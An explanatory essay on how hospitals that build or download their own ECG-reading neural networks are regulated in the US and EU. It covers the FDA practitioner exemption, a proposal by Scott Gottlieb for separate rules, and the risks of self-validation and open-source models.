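Many neural networks that read ECGs start in university hospitals, and some hospitals would like to use their own without becoming device companies. In the United States, whether software counts as a device depends on its purpose, not on who made it. But licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA, and are therefore exempt from the 510(k) process. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a network that reads every ECG in a large hospital. In March 2025 a federal court struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate laboratory tests that hospitals develop themselves, which may discourage the agency from trying something similar with software.

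In October 2026 Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed a separate framework in *JAMA Health Forum*. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that he wants Congress to write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that neither commercial device rules nor a lack of regulation suits them. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

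The case for separate rules is strongest when a hospital uses a model only on its own patients. Requiring tests at three outside sites makes sense for a product sold nationally, but those tests give little evidence of how well a model works in the one hospital that will use it. That hospital can test the model on its own recorders, monitor its own records for drift and withdraw the model the same day if something goes wrong. The cost of a commercial application could also stop hospitals from building tools for rare diseases that companies may never address.

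A missed heart block harms a patient just as much when the hospital wrote the program. A hospital that builds, tests and approves its own model, often with labels from its own past reports, may not notice mistakes that the model shares with those reports. Companies could also fairly complain that they face stricter rules than hospitals for the same function. Even well-resourced centres have trouble maintaining AI tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that such centres scrutinise the tools closely but that it is often unclear who has to make sure they keep working.

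In the EU, a health institution may make and use its own device without review by a notified body if it has a suitable quality system, documents the device, reviews experience from its use and doesn't transfer it to another organisation. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. This condition becomes harder to meet as commercial ECG software improves, which may frustrate hospitals that have a better or cheaper model of their own.

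Open-source models such as DeepECG don't fit into either group. A small hospital could download and run one without having built it, bought it or gained the expertise to check it. If Gottlieb's framework covered only the centre that developed a model, this hospital would need another regulatory route. A reasonable rule would let any hospital use an in-house or open-source model if it first tested the model on its own patients, had someone outside the development team judge the results, and reported serious errors to the regulator. A hospital too small to do this would be safer with a commercial product whose maker is responsible for it.
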